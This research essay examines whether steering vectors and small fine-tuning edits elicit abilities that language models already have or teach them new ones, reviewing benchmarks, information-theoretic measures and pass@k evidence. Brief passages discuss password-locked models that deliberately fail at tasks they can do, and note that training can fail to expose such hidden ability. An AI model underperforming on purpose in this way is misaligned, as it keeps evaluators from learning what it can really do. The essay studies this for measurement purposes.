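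Qwen solved three AIME problems without steering and eight with it. At best, the vector fixed five problems and broke none. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way one time in 16. That would be suggestive for a single planned test, but this was the best of five steering methods, which makes a chance gain more likely.

If steering changes the result on 10% of problems, a 3-point gain exceeds the margin of error only with about 430 problems or more. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size requires about 870. Repeating each AIME problem many times averages out the randomness in the model's sampling, but the result still measures performance on only those 30 problems.

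### Steering against a good prompt

A vector can look effective because it is compared with a poor prompt. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting fairly. They tried to make two Gemma 2 models include each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in answers to unrelated requests. Another model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

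They also tested how well each method detects the concept in a text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detecting the concept | Inducing the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector trained to detect and induce | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompts beat every form of steering, even though Wu and colleagues tuned the steering strength separately for each concept on half of the requests and tested it on the other half.

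As in ChainSearch, the probe is excellent at detection but very poor at steering. To see how this can happen, suppose an activation has two numbers, the first equal to the concept plus some noise and the second equal to the same noise. A good probe subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Steering with that direction also lowers the second number, which is unrelated to the concept and may matter for something else. The difference in means is (1, 0), which changes only the first number.

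Later work strengthens the case for sparse autoencoders more than for steering as a whole. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) found that most features that respond to a concept don't make the model write about it. Selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled their scores in the 9-billion-parameter model. Even a full tripling would raise the original scores of 0.19 and 0.14 to only about 0.57 and 0.42, compared with 1.07 for prompting.

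*Steering LLMs?* (2026) goes further and argues that these features can outperform simple baselines. It uses 20 requests per concept and chooses a steering strength for each feature from 20 options. If it uses the same requests to choose the strengths and to score the results, the comparison favours steering, because a prompt has no strength to tune.

In Cai and colleagues' benchmark, instructions again worked far better than steering on simple constraints, such as avoiding commas or writing in lower case. The models complied 90% to 96% of the time when instructed, and 28% to 39% of the time under the best steering method. No vector made a model end with the exact words "Hope this helps!". Steering one Llama model towards shorter reasoning also reduced its accuracy far more than asking it to be brief did.

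Prompting doesn't always work better than steering for reasoning. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) found that editing activations was mostly better than a prompt-based method at getting a model to use a particular strategy partway through a long solution. That test measured control over the strategy, not accuracy.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that steering improved performance. It studied models' tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. Step-by-step prompting scored 12% to 64% lower than steering in relative terms, while fine-tuning did about as well as steering in most models.

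A steering vector could plausibly help here. The model may already be able to check the form of an argument, and a fixed signal could stop what it has learned about roses from interfering.

### Can researchers predict where steering will work?

Researchers usually find a good layer and strength by trial and error. Billa's score is a guide that takes less work. It measures the share of prompts for which the output step, applied at an intermediate layer, already ranks the right answer first. Billa suggests that steering is likely to work if this score exceeds 10% at some layer, and unlikely to if it stays below 5% at every layer.

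A second measurement helps explain the failures. Billa trained a small network to correct each activation before the output step. If this network can't recover the answer, the layer probably doesn't represent it yet. If the network can but the output step alone can't, the layer represents the answer in a form that a difference-in-means vector cannot use. In Gemma 2 2B, the network recovered every answer about geography at its best layer, while the output step alone never got more than 28% right.

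Billa's results also show why probe accuracy is a poor guide to the best layer for steering. One probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

The score works less well as a guide to reasoning. In Gemma, it stayed at zero until the last third of the layers, so it would rule out steering in the middle of the model. Yet the think vector in Qwen3-8B worked at layer 18 of 36, and the best single trained vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was at layer 16 of 28. A vector that starts a procedure only has to reach the later layers that carry it out, so it doesn't have to line up with the output step as a vector for one next token does.

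*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looks instead at the examples used to build a vector. It tested 36 sets of two-choice questions about personality and behaviour in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering worked better when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were further apart relative to their spread:

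d′ = (distance between the two means) / (typical spread within a group)

If the means are 2 units apart and the spread is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the spread is 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Dividing by the spread may be essential. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) used only the size of the difference between the means and found no meaningful relationship between it and steering quality across 50 behaviours.

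Even where the average effect was positive, steering moved about a third of the answers in the Llama 2 experiments the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across question sets. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave similar results, which suggests the reliability of steering depends more on how the model represents a behaviour than on how the examples are worded.

These measures predict how well a vector changes a stated preference, but they may not predict how well it improves accuracy. In the ChainSearch model, the difference-in-means directions in the attention heads stayed similar from one token position to the next, and probes on those heads separated right from wrong reasoning well. Those directions looked promising by the standards of the personality experiments, but they didn't help the model solve more puzzles.

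## How can eliciting an ability be told apart from adding one?

Suppose a vector raises a model's score, and better formatting, luck and a poor prompt can't explain the gain. We still can't conclude that the ability was latent just because the weights never changed, since that is true of any successful edit to the activations. If "latent" only means that some edit brings the ability out, then almost every ability is latent in almost every model, because an edit at the last layer could dictate each token of the answer.

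*Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, mixes the two descriptions. It says early training expanded the model's "reasoning boundary", which suggests an added ability, by discovering patterns "that were dormant during pretraining", which implies the model already had them.

A useful test must be able to show either that an edit elicited an ability or that it added one. Researchers have measured how much information an edit contains and how few trained parameters it needs to work, and they have tested whether the unedited model ever succeeds. They have also built models whose earlier training they control.

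### What fits in a fixed vector?

A steering vector for one layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers. At 16 bits each, it can store at most

3,584 × 16 = 57,344 bits ≈ 7 kilobytes

That is about 1,200 words of plain text. The vector's actual capacity is probably lower. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate the vector would hold about 900 bytes, but the estimate comes from whole models trained on facts, so it is only a rough guide for vectors.

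A table of all products of two three-digit numbers would have about 405,000 entries, counting 347 × 582 and 582 × 347 once. Each answer takes up to 20 bits, so the table would need about 8 million bits, 140 times the most the vector can hold. A vector that made a model multiply random three-digit numbers correctly therefore could not work by storing the answers.

The vector has room for about 5,700 ten-bit answers to training problems, or for an answer format, a short rule or a paragraph describing long multiplication. But the model's frozen layers have to carry out whatever the vector encodes. A vector that described long multiplication would work only in a model that could already follow such a description and multiply single digits.

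These figures don't apply when a reasoning model chooses vectors during the response, since each choice can add information.

An edit can also contain far more information than it seems to. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* reports that setting fewer than 0.05% of a model's weights to zero matches full fine-tuning in the largest models tested, which have up to 8 billion parameters. Even though this edit only removes weights, it may not be pure elicitation, because the choice of which weights to remove carries information. There are about 2^50,000,000 ways to choose 4 million weights out of 8 billion, so the choice could encode up to 50 million bits, more than 800 times as much as the vector. The method deletes weights from only one type of matrix, which lowers the figure somewhat.

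### Counting the bits a model learns

An edit's capacity is the most it could store, which may be more than it does store. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model learns from its training examples.

Their measure treats a prediction as a way to compress a message. If a model gives the correct label probability p, an efficient code can send that label in log₂(1/p) bits. A label with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1 takes none.

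Imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the labels. She wants Bob to end up with the same trained model as her:

1. Alice encodes the first label using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob.
2. Both train their copies on that label in exactly the same way.
3. They repeat this for each remaining label, which costs fewer bits as the model improves.

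Even the fully trained model may not predict every label perfectly, so some of the bits Alice sends don't correspond to anything it learned. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts them:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on label i just before it trains on that label, and L_test is the final model's average loss per label on new questions. The difference is the information the model learned that also helps with new questions.

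As an example of elicitation, suppose a model can translate words into eight languages and has to translate into one of them without being told which. It gives each of the eight possible translations of "dog" a probability of 1/8. The first example, "perro", takes 3 bits to encode and identifies the language as Spanish. If the model's Spanish is perfect, every later example takes no bits, and the EDL stays at 3 bits.

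Now suppose a model has to sort 100 invented words into eight categories, and nothing about a word hints at its category. A word's category takes 3 bits to encode the first time the word appears and none after that, so training has to teach the model 300 bits. The table shows the expected EDL when each example is a word drawn at random.

| Training examples | Choosing a language: total bits | Bits per example | Learning 100 words: total bits | Bits per example |
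|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 180 | 3 | 0.02 | 162 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 300 | 0.30 |

After one example, the second model has learned one word but still needs 3 bits for 99% of new questions, so its EDL is 3 − 2.97 = 0.03 bits. EDL per example falls from the start when the examples elicit an ability. When they teach one, it first rises, because each new word helps the model on future questions, and then falls as the words start to repeat.

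If the categories changed at random every time a word appeared, each label would take 3 bits to encode both before and after training, so the EDL would be zero even if the model memorised every training example.

*Bits That Count*, published at the ICML conference in 2026, tested the measure on real models. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example could often unlock a large part of its maximum performance. Teaching a model a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

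Donoway and colleagues preview several of these results for Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The expected curves appeared in both families, and shuffling the labels reduced the EDL to almost zero.

The most convincing result comes from an experiment in which researchers taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, before measuring how much it learned from the main task. The earlier training changed the curve from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern and reduced the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. EDL therefore depends on what a model already knows, not just on how hard a task is.

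The preview also reports that small adapters began to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter when eliciting an ability, and at more than 1 bit when teaching one. For 3,584 trained parameters, that would be about 36 to 360 bits for eliciting and more than 3,584 bits for teaching. A pure storage limit should not depend on whether the information is new, so the lower threshold may partly reflect how little information elicitation needs. Donoway and colleagues say the reason for the thresholds is still an open question.

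EDL has some weaknesses as a test:

- A model that learns nothing also has an EDL of zero, so a low figure suggests elicitation only if performance improves a lot.
- A short new rule costs few bits, so teaching one can look like elicitation.
- Learning the answer format adds bits early in training. Donoway and colleagues suggest counting only the answer tokens, but this is difficult when the training text is a long solution that mixes reasoning with style.
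- Slow training keeps the labels expensive for longer, so the result depends on the training method.

Researchers could measure EDL for a vector trained on example text by recording the model's loss on each example before updating the vector on it. EDL is harder to measure for vectors trained with a reward, because Donoway and colleagues define it only for supervised training.

### How few trained parameters are enough?

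A simpler approach is to limit how many parameters can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) trained randomly chosen parameters and froze the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

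A logistic curve, which has an S shape, fits the relationship between the number of parameters and gap recovery. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the number of parameters P, we can write it as

gap recovery = 1 / (1 + (P₀/P)^s)

where P₀ is the number that recovers half of the gap and s sets how steep the curve is. For illustration, take P₀ = 100 and s = 0.64. Ten parameters would then recover 19% of the gap, 1,000 would recover 81%, and 10,000 would recover 95%.

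Because the parameters were chosen at random, the result can't depend on finding a few especially important ones. The paper calls its figures upper bounds on the smallest number needed, since a better choice might need fewer.

As with the 13-parameter adapter, so few numbers can't contain most of the ability, but much of the gain may be formatting. The curve would be more informative next to one for a task the model certainly could not do beforehand. If the second curve lay far to the right of the first, that would help distinguish eliciting from teaching.

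It also helps to compare how different models respond to the same small intervention. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on just 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse.

The smaller models did get better at predicting reasoning text they had not trained on. They seem to have learned what the traces look like without learning to solve more problems. The traces alone were not enough to supply the ability, so the largest model must have had something the others lacked. That could be latent reasoning ability, but larger models may also be better at learning new things from few examples.

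### Does the unedited model ever succeed?

If a model sometimes solves a problem without steering, it must have some ability to solve it. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. The model's pass@k on a test is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over all the problems.

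*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning by whether they solve a problem in at least one of k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics problems with images.

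The curves can cross when training makes a model reliable on some problems but stops it from solving others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. On AIME 2024, given enough attempts, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. They also found that the base model gave the trained model's responses a high probability, but they checked this on only two problems.

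Lucky guesses are a serious concern at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and five of six on AIME. Lucky guesses are less of a concern for the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

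In the same test, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed clearly ahead of its base model at every k plotted. This suggests that distillation adds ability, as Venhoff and colleagues argue, and it is better evidence than the failure of their steering vectors. Even so, part of the distilled model's lead may come from a way of working that the base model could use but rarely starts.

Some steering vectors can be made only if the model sometimes solves the training problems. A vector trained with a reward learns only from problems where some attempts succeed, and a difference-in-means vector made from a model's own correct solutions requires the model to have produced some. Neither requirement ensures that the model sometimes succeeds on new problems. A vector can be fitted to another model's text even if the model being steered never solves the training problems.

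### Why failed attempts don't show that an ability is missing

A password-locked model may fail every attempt at a problem it could easily solve with the password. Even training can fail to reveal such an ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning on their locked models, the results depended strongly on how bad the models' answers were without the password. Training worked less well on competition mathematics when the model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which is very poor at such problems. When the locked model produced random tokens, there were no good attempts to reward.

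Long solutions create a similar problem without any lock. Suppose a solution has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the solution about once in 38,000 attempts, so its pass@1024 is only 2.7%. If a vector raised its reliability to 99.9% per step, it would succeed on 90% of single attempts. The vector would seem to have added the ability, although the model could already do each step most of the time.

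The cut-off for k is partly arbitrary because, as Yue and colleagues point out, a program choosing tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof. They argue that 128 or 1,024 is a realistic number of attempts. Success within that limit is therefore meaningful, though failure is much harder to interpret.

Later results also complicate the claim that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely. In *Ring-Zero*, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept improving. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) counts a rise in pass@k at large k as an expansion of what the model can solve. But the early rise could also have happened because the model learned to format its answers or finish its solutions.

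The same paper explains why ordinary reinforcement learning may struggle to extend the range of problems a model can solve. The model fails every attempt at problems outside that range, which leaves no successes to reinforce. Progress on them has to carry over from easier problems that the model sometimes solves.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* gives cleaner evidence because its authors controlled all of the model's training data. They pretrained a transformer on chains of simple symbol replacements, then rewarded only correct final answers. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar grammar in which "a" can become "qs" and "h" can become "aps" or "gna". The pretraining examples show single replacements, not the combined ones the paper studies later.

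After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers helped at first but then levelled off. Because the pretrained model did occasionally solve these problems, the first successes may still have come from chance combinations. But after reinforcement learning, the model regularly used a strategy it had almost never used before.

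### Controlling what the model learned before

The best way to tell whether a model already had an ability is to control that in advance. Researchers do this with locked models, which they know have the ability. But tests on locked models don't show what the same steering method would do to a model that never had it.

A full test would use two models that score equally low on a skill, one that has learned it but hides it and one that has never learned it. Researchers would then build a vector for each model in the same way.

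| | Score rises in the model without the skill | Score stays low in the model without the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises in the model hiding the skill | The method can add the skill, or raises scores in some other way | The method elicits the skill |
| Score stays low in the model hiding the skill | The method adds the skill but can't undo the lock | The method does neither |

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) applies similar reasoning to reinforcement learning. Its task uses arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after dividing by 11 matters, and gives the numbers shuffled names so that the model can't rely on ordinary arithmetic. In some problems the model must find the result of a series of steps, and in others it is given the result and must find the starting number.

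They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve these problems by working forward, working backward, or using either method at random. Working forward suits the first type and working backward suits the second. The examples had two to five steps, and the table shows accuracy on problems with six to nine.

| Methods taught | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
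|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could already use both methods quickly learned which one suited each type of problem. The others never learned the method they lacked. The backward-only model, for example, scored about 12% on the first type of problem both before and after training, not much above the 9% expected from guessing among 11 answers.

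Choosing between methods looks like elicitation, because the model could already carry out both. A fixed vector might partly guide this choice. If it pushed the model towards working backward on every problem, it would probably help with one type and hurt with the other, unless later layers could combine the vector's signal with information about the problem's type.

The backward-only model also improved from 39% to 96% on the problems that suit its method, but not when it trained only on short problems. The model kept its original method but learned to use it reliably over longer chains. Its original weights supported the method, but probably not this level of skill.

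### When the parts exist but the model has never combined them

Suppose a model can reverse a word and can remove its vowels, but fails when asked to do both. If a steering vector makes it succeed, the result isn't fully explained either by an ability the model already had or by one the vector added.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model individual made-up functions that transform strings of text, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to combinations such as g(f(x)). The model learned to apply combinations it had not seen, including chains longer than those in training. The skill also transferred to a different task for which the model had learned only the separate parts.

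Training with ordinary next-token prediction on the same data produced none of these results. In their write-up, Yuan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on the separate functions didn't help the model combine them. They also argue that the impression from pass@k that reinforcement learning only reorders existing answers arises mainly on tasks where the base model already does well.

Other studies mostly agree that training has to include problems that combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found large gains on those skills but little improvement on problems that combined them. For example, accuracy did not improve on problems that combined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots.

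*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one became part of the other. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy with this method and 40% with ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 80% and 70%.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a less encouraging result, which they note is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. Reinforcement learning extended their model's skill to problems with three to five parts when its worked examples had included two-part problems, but training on the same long problems gave no improvement when the examples had covered only the separate skills.

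The size of the first step may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues could reward simple combinations, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems that had at least three parts. Lucky guesses may also matter. With 11 possible answers, a group of eight random guesses contains at least one correct answer 53% of the time, so the reward would often reinforce bad reasoning. A transformed string is much harder to guess. Starting with two-part problems, or using a task with more possible answers, would test these explanations.

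A model that fails at a task may lack only a small part of the ability it needs. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that success depends heavily on recognising that a task is a combination and matching each known skill to the right step. If a model knows 25 functions, specifying an ordered pair of them takes only log₂ 625 ≈ 9.3 bits, far less information than learning the functions requires. Yet if the model learned the general procedure of applying one function to the output of another, it could solve problems based on all 625 pairs. The number of new problems it can solve is therefore a poor measure of how much it had to learn.

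A vector that makes a model combine latent functions should count as eliciting an ability if the model can already combine skills. If the model combines other functions, or combines these when asked to work step by step, the vector is eliciting an existing procedure. If the model combines nothing under any prompt or in thousands of attempts, the vector has probably added something, even though the separate functions were latent. The backtracking direction in base Llama 3.1 8B, which does not make that model backtrack, seems closer to the second case.

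Researchers could check what a vector added by training it on combinations of some functions and testing it on combinations of others that the model also knows. If the vector helped only with the functions used in training, that would suggest it stores specific combinations. Success on the others would mean that it produces a general way of combining skills. Running the same test on the unsteered model, with good prompts and many attempts, would help show whether the model could already combine skills this way.
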